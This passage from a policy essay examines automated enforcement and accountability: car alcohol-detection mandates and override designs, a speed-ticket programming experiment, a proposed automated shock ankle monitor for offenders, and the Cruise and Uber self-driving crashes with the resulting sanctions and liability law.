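Representative Keith Self of Texas asked people to imagine a woman who can't start her car to flee an attacker because it wrongly classifies her as impaired, or an injured farmer whose truck classifies him as drunk. Massie said the dashboard could be "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". He gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts off.

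Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, replied that nobody has a right to drive drunk and that the law affects only those who choose to drive drunk or high. The first claim is correct, but the second would be true only if the system had no false positives. If the woman in Self's example is sober, MADD's reply doesn't address her case, because she hasn't claimed a right to drive drunk.

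Better sensors would help a sober woman, and software that waited for more evidence than one swerve could spare Massie's mother. Neither would help a woman who had been drinking at home when her partner attacked her. The sensor would classify her correctly and the car would refuse her, although driving drunk to the end of the road might be the least dangerous thing she could do. Criminal law has a defence of necessity for some cases like this. She could drive, and a court could decide afterwards whether the danger was real and whether she had a safer way out. A breath sensor can't make that judgement because it can't detect the man running towards the car. An outward-facing camera wouldn't solve the problem either, since it would have to distinguish an attacker from a friend trying to take her keys.

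The woman could break the law and explain herself later, but not if the car won't move. The simplest remedy is an emergency override, a button that lets the driver move the car after it has refused. To discourage ordinary drunk drivers from using it, the car could travel only at low speed, flash its lights and call the emergency services, who would ask for an explanation. Section 24220 seems to allow such a design, because it requires the car to "prevent or limit" driving.

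Some drunk drivers would press the override button without an emergency. If one in ten did, up to a tenth of the estimated benefit could be lost, or about 940 lives a year, though the low speed would save some of those. Probably far fewer people would die each year because they could not drive away drunk from danger, although no one seems to have counted them. On numbers alone, the victims of drunk driving have a strong case against an override with few restrictions. A restricted override is easier to defend because a slow car with its lights flashing is much less likely to kill someone.

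The statute does not require any means of reversing a refusal, such as an override, a second test or human review. Massie and Blaze Media fairly criticize the statute for this, but NHTSA has not yet written the rule and could presumably require a retest after ten minutes or a staffed telephone line. A telephone line would help a stranded commuter more than a woman trying to escape an attacker.

A wrongly refused driver might also want to sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a federal standard giving carmakers a choice of restraint systems barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag. If NHTSA's rule set an acceptable error rate, a carmaker whose cars met it might argue, much as Medtronic did over its device, that federal regulation barred the suit. The driver's ability to challenge the company in court may depend on how NHTSA words the rule.

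### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

An alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre seems to leave software very little to decide. So does a speed limit, which is why Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues (2013) chose one for the experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and gave the data, along with the speed limits on the route, to 52 programmers. Each programmer independently wrote a program to identify violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, another had instructions to enforce its intent, and a third received a detailed written specification.

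For the same journey by the same driver, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to settle questions that the speed limit left open, such as how many offences a driver commits by staying slightly above it for five minutes. The answer could be one or, if the sensor takes a reading every second, 300. They also had to decide whether to ignore one mile an hour over the limit, either because the sensor could be wrong or because a police officer would ignore it.

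An officer at the roadside answers such questions one driver at a time. In the experiment, the programmers answered them in advance for every driver, without legal training and perhaps without noticing that they were making law. When programmers are given a detailed specification, the person who wrote it makes those choices instead. Automatic enforcement therefore moves discretion from the officer to whoever writes the rule, and a driver who gets 300 tickets can't ask an officer at the roadside to explain them.

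Section 24220 would move discretion in the same way. If a sensor can be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, a car that refuses at a reading of 0.08 will stop some drivers whose true level is a legal 0.07. Setting the car to refuse at 0.09 would protect them but let more drivers over the limit through. Somebody also has to choose how many readings to take, how long a refused driver must wait and whether the car should stop if the reading rises above the limit during the trip. Congress has answered none of these questions. If NHTSA answers them in a rule, it must first invite public comment, and people can challenge the rule in court. If NHTSA leaves them to the carmakers, each company's engineers may choose differently, as the 52 programmers did, and the settings may be trade secrets.

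The experiment was about speeding tickets, so it doesn't show how much alcohol sensors would differ from one another. A tight federal standard would probably make them vary much less than the programs did. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that software simply applies the law, even when the law is a numerical limit.

### The case for some inefficiency

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that governments should keep some inefficiency in automated enforcement. People are slow and expensive, but they can consider circumstances that a program has no category for. Legislators also wrote many laws assuming that the police would enforce them only some of the time. A speed limit may be tolerable because officers usually overlook slight speeding, and a machine that punished every instance would in effect create a stricter law that no legislature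 had voted for.

This argument is convincing for speeding but weaker for drunk driving. Few people think the 0.08 limit is reasonable only because the police miss most drivers who exceed it. Police officers can also be as unfair as shop guards in choosing whom to let off, and their leniency doesn't benefit other people on the road.

The argument is more useful for deciding which steps should be inefficient. A car could test every driver quickly and automatically but be slow to act on the result, by repeating the test, limiting speed before stopping the car, and keeping the emergency button. It could also delete the readings so that the police or an insurer could not later use them to penalise drivers. Section 24220 does not settle who may keep the data. MADD says it does not support collecting any, but the manufacturer of an internet-connected car could easily store a record of every refusal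 unless the rule forbade it.

Each of these measures would let some drunk drivers through. The two-test rule in the earlier calculation missed only one more impaired driver in a hundred, and it spared 999 in every thousand of the sober drivers whom a single test would have stopped. A regulator who wanted to go further, for example by letting any driver cancel a refusal without giving a reason, would have to explain to families like the Abbases why the extra freedom justified the additional deaths.

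## A proposed ankle device that would shock offenders

*Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis* (2018) proposes that most offenders in the United States serve their sentences outside prison, wearing an ankle device. The device would immobilise them with an electric shock if they tried to escape or committed another crime. Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf, who wrote the paper, are legal academics in Australia, and their system is only a proposal.

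### What would set off the shock

An ankle bracelet would track the offender's location and detect whether he had left the area his sentence confined him to. He would also wear sensors, and computers would check the data for "unlawful or suspicious activity". A conducted energy device, the kind of weapon sold as the Taser, would disable him. Police Tasers use 50,000 volts to cause involuntary muscle contractions, according to *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*. Ordinary prisons would hold only people who had committed capital offences or equivalent crimes and people who had tried to escape from the new kind of custody.

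Bagaric and colleagues propose that the device shock an offender who tries to leave the permitted area or commits another crime. In a later version of the proposal, in *Prison Abolition*, Bagaric, Hunter and Svilar (2021) write of halting "potentially harmful acts before they occur". To do that, the software would have to predict what a person was about to do, and distinguish a man about to hit someone from one who was only angry.

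It is less clear whether the system would be fully automated or whether a person could intervene. In the 2018 proposal, the shock devices are "used remotely", which could mean by software or by an officer at a screen. Mann (2025), in *Automation*, describes the devices as immobilising people automatically. The criminologist Mike Nellis, in *Thinking about the futures of electronic monitoring*, calls the shocks "possibly automated".

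### How much of it exists

Several of the device's parts are already in use. *Who Should Be on Electronic Monitoring* (Kirk-Werner, 2026) reports that electronic monitoring is increasing. The magazine Logic describes an ankle monitor, LOC8, whose accelerometer could show a parole officer when the wearer is asleep or moving. Inquest's *Carceral AI* reports that some facilities force incarcerated people to wear bracelets that transmit live biometric data. Truthdig's *The Insidiousness of New Digital Tools in the Criminal Legal System* describes a study, begun in August 2020, in which people on parole received bracelets that measured heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol. The researchers hoped to identify when stress might lead someone into "risky behaviors".

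These devices only take measurements. American officers have used remote-controlled stun belts on prisoners since the 1990s, but an officer decides when to press the button. In 2025 Mann still listed automatic shock bracelets among applications that people had advocated and that "may develop over time". Nellis expects nobody will ever carry out the full scheme. It is unclear whether any government has formally considered it.

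### The case for the scheme

The United States spends about $80 billion a year imprisoning more than two million people, or nearly $40,000 each. Bagaric and colleagues think their system would cost a fraction of that and could let the country close more than 95% of its prisons, while still punishing offenders proportionately and protecting the public.

Prison also does harm that the device might avoid. A wearer could live with his family, perhaps keep his job, and be safer from assault by prisoners. *Logic* questions whether technologists should build electronic monitors at all, but accepts that most wearers are better off out in the world. Anyone who rejects the shock because it hurts has to weigh that pain against the harm the wearer may suffer in prison.

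Most of these benefits come from releasing people from prison, so the shock needs a separate justification. Latzer and Demchsak (2025), who support electronic monitoring, see tremendous potential for it to deter crime. If tracking alone deters a burglar, shocking him is unnecessary. The shock matters for people who would attack someone even while being tracked. Legislatures would be reluctant to release them without a way to stop them immediately, so the claim about closing 95% of prisons probably depends on the shock.

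Nellis doubts that a substitute would empty the prisons. He argues that mass incarceration grew more because prisons served to contain the problems created by racism, extreme inequality and the destruction of the social safety net than because the United States lacked an alternative. The spread of existing monitors gives him some support. Balakrishnan (2024) finds that bail reform and pandemic releases expanded GPS monitoring of people awaiting trial "far beyond the footprint of physical incarceration". If shock bracelets spread in the same way, many wearers would be people no court would have locked up, and the savings would shrink.

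### Whether a rule can judge necessity and proportion

Police officers may use force only when they need it for a lawful purpose, and only in proportion to the threat. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court told judges to assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, and to consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. Officers often misjudge these factors. Graham was a diabetic having an insulin reaction, and an officer thought he was drunk.

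A rule written in advance can take account of some of this. The wearer's conviction is already on record, and a legislature could forbid shocks for minor breaches. But tracking makes a shock harder to justify for a simple escape, because the police know where the man is and can collect him. The need is greater if he is walking towards the home of a former partner he has threatened to kill. A narrow rule might allow a shock only if he is close to her home and has ignored a spoken warning.

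Even that rule would go wrong in some cases. The man might be on a bus diverted past her street. Under the broader rule that Bagaric and colleagues propose, the device might shock someone fleeing a burning house, making him collapse at the edge of his permitted area. The danger of the shock also varies from moment to moment. A man who falls on grass may only be bruised, but one on a ladder could die, and one carrying a baby could drop her. Programmers could write exceptions for these cases only if the device could detect a fire, a ladder or a baby.

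Constant monitoring also gives the software many chances to make a mistake. If 1.8 million people wore the device and the software checked each of them once a minute, it would make about 946 billion checks a year. An error in one check per million would produce about 946,000 wrong shocks a year, or roughly one for every two wearers.

Under the rule from the spring-gun cases, a corrections agency could not excuse a needless shock by saying that the software had delivered it. A legislature could change what the agency may lawfully do, but it would then have to decide whether the shock was a restraint or a punishment. A restraint is justified only while the danger lasts, and punishment for a new crime should follow a trial, which the wearer would not have had.

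### A fight at a bus stop

Nellis describes the proposed sensors as a harness that monitors posture and behaviour, including sleeping, talking and fighting. Suppose a man serving a sentence for assault is waiting at a bus stop inside his permitted area when a stranger grabs him by the collar, punches him and tries to take his phone. The man punches back. The location check detects no violation, but the harness registers sudden arm movements and shouting, and the software classifies him as fighting.

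That classification is correct, but it doesn't establish that he is committing a crime. That depends on who started the fight and whether he is using more force than he needs to defend himself, and the sensors on his own body don't measure either of those things.

If the software shocks the wearer, his muscles contract and he falls, and the robber can go on hitting him while he can't defend himself. A higher threshold might prevent that shock, but a man beating his wife while she fought back could produce much the same readings, and the software would then miss the assault. A robber who knew about the bracelet could also drag the wearer across the boundary to set off the location trigger and disable him.

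Suppose the system alerts an officer in a control room, who has ten seconds to approve or cancel the shock. If she sees only the sensor readings, she has no more information than the software. Video would help, but not if the camera came on only after the software detected a fight, when both men would already be throwing punches. She could also tell the men to stop through the device and send a patrol car. An officer at the bus stop could step between them, though he might arrive late and use his Taser on the wrong man. The remote officer's review is useful only if she has better evidence than the software and enough time to use it.

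### Consent when the alternative is prison

Bagaric and colleagues write that offenders would be "required" to wear the bracelets and "compelled" to wear the sensors, which doesn't sound like consent. A defender could still argue that most prisoners would choose the device over a cell, and many probably would. *From Decarceration to E-carceration* objects to similar reasoning about existing monitors. Courts have called these a favour because the wearer consented, although the wearer had only one other option.

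Consent can be valid even when both options are bad. A patient at high risk of sudden death can validly consent to an implanted defibrillator because the doctor did not create the danger. With the ankle device, the state creates the alternative, which is prison. The device is a genuine offer of something better if five years in prison would have been a fair sentence, but if five years was too long, or the prison was unfit to live in, the state is using an unjust threat to obtain agreement. So the worse Bagaric and colleagues show American imprisonment to be, the weaker a prisoner's preference for the device is as evidence of valid consent.

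The comparison with prison is also false for anyone who would not otherwise have gone to prison. In *Punitive Surveillance*, Weisburd (2022) notes that officials often promote invasive monitoring as a humane substitute for incarceration. In a shorter essay, *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of “Better-than-Incarceration” Reasoning*, Weisburd accepts that the comparison is sometimes appropriate but says that people who make it often reason badly, which harms those it is supposed to help.

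People awaiting trial would be under particular pressure to accept the device if a government extended the scheme to them. An innocent person might accept the risk of shocks to keep a job until the trial. *Mass incarceration is a feature not a bug* (O'Shea, 2018) reports that people awaiting trial made up about a third of Australia's 41,270 prisoners at the end of 2017.

For consent to carry much weight, a court would have to set a fair prison term before anyone offered the device. The offender would need a lawyer and reliable figures on how often the device shocks people wrongly. He would also have to be free to change his mind and serve the remaining time in prison without a penalty. Even then, he could accept a risk only for himself, not for a child he might be carrying when the shock came. His preference also would not settle what the state may offer. A government would not have to provide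 flogging just because some prisoners might choose it over five years in a cell.

### Who would answer for a wrongful shock

The corrections agency would be most clearly responsible for a shock. Like the Brineys with their shotgun, it would have decided in advance what would trigger the device, and it would also know who was wearing it. Private companies' involvement would make responsibility harder to assign. Weisburd points out that for-profit companies already track and analyse data about people on probation and parole. After a wrongful shock, the manufacturer might blame the agency's settings, while the agency blamed the software. A statute could avoid this by making the agency pay the injured person first and then letting it recover the money from the company.

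Proving that the shock was wrong may be harder than finding a defendant. If the device shocked a man to prevent an assault, the record might show that he had raised his arm, but not what he would have done next. Cardiologists can examine a stored heart signal to tell whether a defibrillator misread it, but there is no equivalent check for an assault that did not take place. A wearer who had to prove that he would not have hit anyone would nearly always lose, so the agency should bear the burden of proof.

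A false reading could also lead to imprisonment, because Bagaric and colleagues would hold people who try to escape in conventional prisons. A location error could knock a man down in his own garden and then be used as evidence for locking him up. The decision to imprison him doesn't need to be automated for speed, because there is time for a hearing at which he can challenge the reading.

### Somatic surveillance

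*Somatic surveillance* (Monahan and Wall, 2007), published eleven years before the shock proposal, examines technology that monitors bodily functions and intervenes in them. In their account, such systems turn the body into a node on an information network, which allows control through remote commands, automated responses or the person's own self-management. Monahan and Wall studied nanotechnology systems for battlefield soldiers, commercial health monitors, and implanted radio-frequency chips that identify hospital patients. They argue that these systems detach bodies from their social contexts, which makes highly individualised control easier and turns the functions of life into commodities.

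We can test whether Monahan and Wall have found anything wrong with the proposed device beyond error and coercion by imagining that it never misfires and that the wearer freely chose it over a fair prison sentence.

Part of their objection then disappears. At the bus stop, the device gave a wrongful shock because it didn't take into account one piece of social context, who had started the fight. A device that never made such mistakes would have to take that into account.

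Even a flawless device could leave the causes of an offence, which may include drinking or debt, unaddressed, and Nellis complains that the proposal leaves out probation. But a government could combine monitoring with help, as the parole study did by connecting people with jobs. Prison cuts people off from their social context more than a bracelet worn at home does. The worry about commodification also depends on how a government runs the scheme. Logic reports that a monitoring company itself decides whether a wearer can afford to pay, but a public agency could provide the device free.

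The device would also affect the wearer's daily life. *Surveillance, Data and Embodiment* (2016) argues that the data bodies give off increasingly structures how people experience things. A man who knows that a sudden movement could bring a shock may stop running for the bus or wrestling with his children. A perfect device would make this caution unnecessary, but he couldn't be sure that his was perfect. He would also eat and sleep with a weapon strapped to his leg that somebody else controlled, whereas a prison guard who carries a Taser doesn't hold it against a sleeping prisoner.

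Monahan and Wall's account helps identify this loss, which a count of wrong shocks would leave out. The loss is probably not serious enough to rule out a reliable device for someone who would otherwise spend ten years in prison, but it is a good reason to refuse the device for someone who would otherwise get ordinary probation.

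## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

The ankle device is only a proposal, but robotaxis already carry passengers. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), badly injured a woman in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

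Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides.

### Seventeen seconds on 5th Street

The two cars were waiting side by side at a red light. They pulled away on green, and the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her. They come from Exponent and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the timelines in the two reports.

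| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
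| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off with her underneath | rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. But Exponent also calculated that braking the moment she landed would have avoided the collision. The software began to brake half a second after that. By then it was no longer tracking the pedestrian reliably and was reacting only to something in the road ahead.

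Koopman objects that the engineers sometimes judge the car as a superior machine and sometimes as an ordinary driver. He also criticises the car's earlier acceleration. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane because the software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower approach would have left more time to stop, though it might not have prevented the first impact.

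### How a wrong category caused a second injury

The software estimated how serious a collision was and selected a response. After a severe frontal collision, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side impact, it would pull over to the outermost lane, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash.

The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software located the impact using the last position it had recorded for her, which was beside the car. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over.

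The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. This error had little to do with whether she was human, since for this purpose the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person. The robotaxi's map also had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop, even though the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane.

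Pulling over would have been sensible if the car had scraped somebody standing beside it, but it was dangerous with a person under the wheels. The robotaxi missed a frontal collision and injured the victim again by pulling over, whereas the system at the shop door in Portland simply let a thief in when it missed him.

The software briefly detected her legs under the car but still did not classify or track them. Her body held the car back and one wheel spun. The difference in wheel speeds triggered a fault that made the car stop. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

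Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. Anyone who got out would have found the pedestrian at once, because her lower legs were sticking out from under the car, and one of the robotaxi's cameras showed them throughout.

Contractors who monitored Cruise's cars remotely from Arizona connected to this one within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. One later recalled seeing her flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. They could not have reviewed the manoeuvre beforehand, because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for them. He suggests that public anger over stalled robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way so quickly.

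There is good reason for an implanted defibrillator not to wait for human review, since a patient in fibrillation may die during the delay. Cruise had a much weaker reason to let its car move without review. A stationary car might have blocked another driver for a minute or been hit, but its hazard lights could have reduced the risk of a collision. Human drivers don't always behave well either. The Nissan's driver braked only after hitting the pedestrian, and then fled.

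### What Cruise told the authorities

One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene saw blood and pieces of skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matthew Wood, told colleagues in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials that morning.

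Cruise planned to play the officials a 45-second video and answer whatever they asked. At the meeting with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the video kept cutting out on Wood's home internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, which one of the company's lawyers had called the "biggest issue" during preparations. Cruise sent the agency the full video a few hours later, but the crash report it filed that afternoon left out the dragging, even though the form asked what happened after the crash. In a follow-up report a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing to update.

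California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says the video it saw that day ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to, but that a bad connection may have kept the DMV from seeing the end. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV that the car had dragged the pedestrian. One employee remembered hearing that a colleague who attended the meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

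The video played properly at a meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. When one official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise confirmed that it was. Officials could therefore learn about the dragging from Cruise that day only if they saw the end of the video and knew what to ask.

Journalists had less chance of finding out about the dragging, because Cruise showed them a shorter video that left it out. Its press team also told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept saying this after the team's senior members knew it was untrue. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a Forbes article on 6 October, based on what a local politician had said.

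Early news stories had left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives were preoccupied with correcting them. That explains why they kept talking about the first collision, but it does not excuse false information about the second. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the officials Cruise had briefed.

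### Sanctions for the injury and for the concealment

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It considered the cars unsafe around pedestrians, and it said that Cruise had put the public at risk by failing to disclose the manoeuvre.

| When | Who imposed or agreed it | Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | Both |
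| November 2023 | Cruise, through a recall filed with NHTSA | New software for 950 cars | The behaviour that injured her |
| May 2024 (press reports) | Cruise and the injured woman | Settlement of $8 million to $12 million | The injury |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | Withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
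| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report |

Cruise told NHTSA that, with the new software, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The recall therefore corrected the fault but was not a penalty. Neither Cruise nor the woman announced the settlement amount, so the figure in the table is less certain than the official penalties.

The three fines total $2,112,500, and all were for what Cruise said or failed to say. No authority fined the company for running the woman over or dragging her. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the agreement. This admission is hard to reconcile with the more lenient impression Quinn Emanuel's findings had given ten months earlier.

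Cruise probably paid about four to six times as much in the settlement as in all the fines combined, but a settlement compensates the victim without requiring the company to explain itself in public. In Bovens's terms, Cruise had to answer to several forums for its conduct after the injury, but no jury considered the design of the manoeuvre.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its staff, though most of those laid off presumably had nothing to do with the crash or the briefings.

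In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only cause. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, eventually forced Cruise to shut down its operations. He may be right, but the three weeks between the crash and the suspension are weak evidence for this. The DMV could hardly have acted on the dragging before it knew about it, and might have suspended the permits sooner if Cruise had disclosed it.

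### The test driver in Tempe

Five years earlier, a self-driving test car with a human at the wheel had killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the system failed.

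The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the category several times. The investigators explained that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in *Fortune*, 2019).

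The software predicted an object's path partly from its category and its earlier movements, but it stopped using the earlier movements whenever the category changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software predicted her path afresh, sometimes as if she were standing still.

The software did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because it often raised false alarms. When the delay ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow gently. Uber had accepted slower reactions to real hazards to reduce unnecessary emergency stops, and it relied on the operator to compensate. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

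Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, instead of watching the road, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without explaining the decision in detail. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

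### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can play a similar role when an automated system fails. The operator, who may have had little control over the system, takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where investigators and the press focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the designs that had confused them.

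Vasquez fits this description only partly. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal and was paid to watch the road, and looking up might have saved Herzberg's life. An operator who did everything right and was still blamed would be a clearer example.

But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, points out that the NTSB described how poorly people stay alert while monitoring a reliable machine, yet named her inattention as the probable cause. The site goes slightly too far in saying the board blamed only her, since the board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

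Vasquez was at fault, but she bore more than her share of the consequences. Several of Uber's decisions made the crash more likely, and nobody at the company faced a criminal charge for them.

The Cruise car had no safety driver who could be prosecuted as Vasquez was. Prosecuting the remote contractors would have made no sense, because they connected too late to prevent the dragging and the car had not waited for their advice. Attention went to the company's design and its executives' conduct. Cruise had chosen in advance what its machine would do, as had the couple who rigged the shotgun in the Iowa farmhouse.

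Even when a car has no driver, a junior employee could still take the blame. Cruise had a paralegal prepare its crash reports to NHTSA. He said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report, and company policy let him file the second without review. A less thorough inquiry might have blamed only him, but Quinn Emanuel showed that the first report needed approval from a communications director and a deputy general counsel, who already knew about the dragging.

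### Outsiders and the company's own data

After an ordinary crash, investigators can ask the driver what happened. The driver may lie or misremember, but is independent of the manufacturer. After the San Francisco crash, only Cruise had the sensor records needed to explain why the robotaxi had moved again.

Cruise chose Exponent to analyse those records. Exponent relied on information from Cruise and states that it cannot guarantee the information was complete. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is redacted in the published version. The redactions include most of the explanation of how the software processed the collision, so outside engineers cannot check the calculation behind Exponent's published conclusion about the side impact.

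The Quinn Emanuel report repeated Cruise's statement that this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. But *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023) lists an earlier one, on 26 August, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph and an ambulance took the person away. Cruise may have been using a narrower definition of injury, but the Quinn Emanuel report does not mention the earlier collision.

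The police and firefighters saw where the woman was lying, there was blood on the road, and bystanders posted video of the robotaxi's final position. A Cruise engineer warned colleagues that people could work out that the car had moved by comparing this footage with the company's video. Outsiders could tell from the physical evidence that the car had dragged her, but not that its software had recorded a side impact or that the map was wrong.

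This dependence comes more from the software than from the absence of a driver. Vasquez could not have told anyone that the computer had been changing how it classified Herzberg, so the NTSB also had to get that from Uber's data. The Tempe case differed mainly in that a public agency examined the data and published its findings. A driverless car may record far more about a crash than a human driver would remember. Cruise's cameras captured the Nissan hitting the woman, which helped establish the role of a driver who had left the scene.

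A collision on 23 January 2026 raises the same problem. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

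The second figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver. The model is peer-reviewed, but the comparison is with a driver "in this same situation", which seems to mean one already travelling at 17 mph. A careful parent might have been driving more slowly past a school at 8:30 a.m. The NTSB is investigating and has released preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), so this time the public won't have to rely on the company's account alone.

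### Whether two cases show a pattern

Two cases are too few to show that prosecutors blame the human if there is one and the company if there isn't, and these two differ in too many other ways. Herzberg died, while the woman in San Francisco survived. Vasquez was looking away from the road. Cruise misled a federal agency, and the only criminal charge announced against it was for doing so. Cruise might have paid no fines if it had told the truth, and an Uber executive might also have been prosecuted if he or she had filed a false report.

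A driver's presence does not always shield the manufacturer from liability. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver of a Tesla and 33% to the company. The driver was using Autopilot, which assists drivers but requires them to keep watching the road, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

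Legislation is better evidence of a pattern because it applies to every company. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. Under Texas traffic law, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator, whether or not anyone is in the car.

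Britain has gone further with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government does not expect to bring the whole scheme into force until 2027. If the scheme works as planned, someone using an authorised car could not be prosecuted, as Vasquez was, for failing to watch the road, but a test driver in an experimental car still could.

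These laws support the idea that removing the driver directs attention to the company, though this happens because legislators chose it. The Texas and British rules show that legislators can make that choice even when someone is sitting in the car, so automation creates a responsibility gap here only if lawmakers don't assign responsibility.

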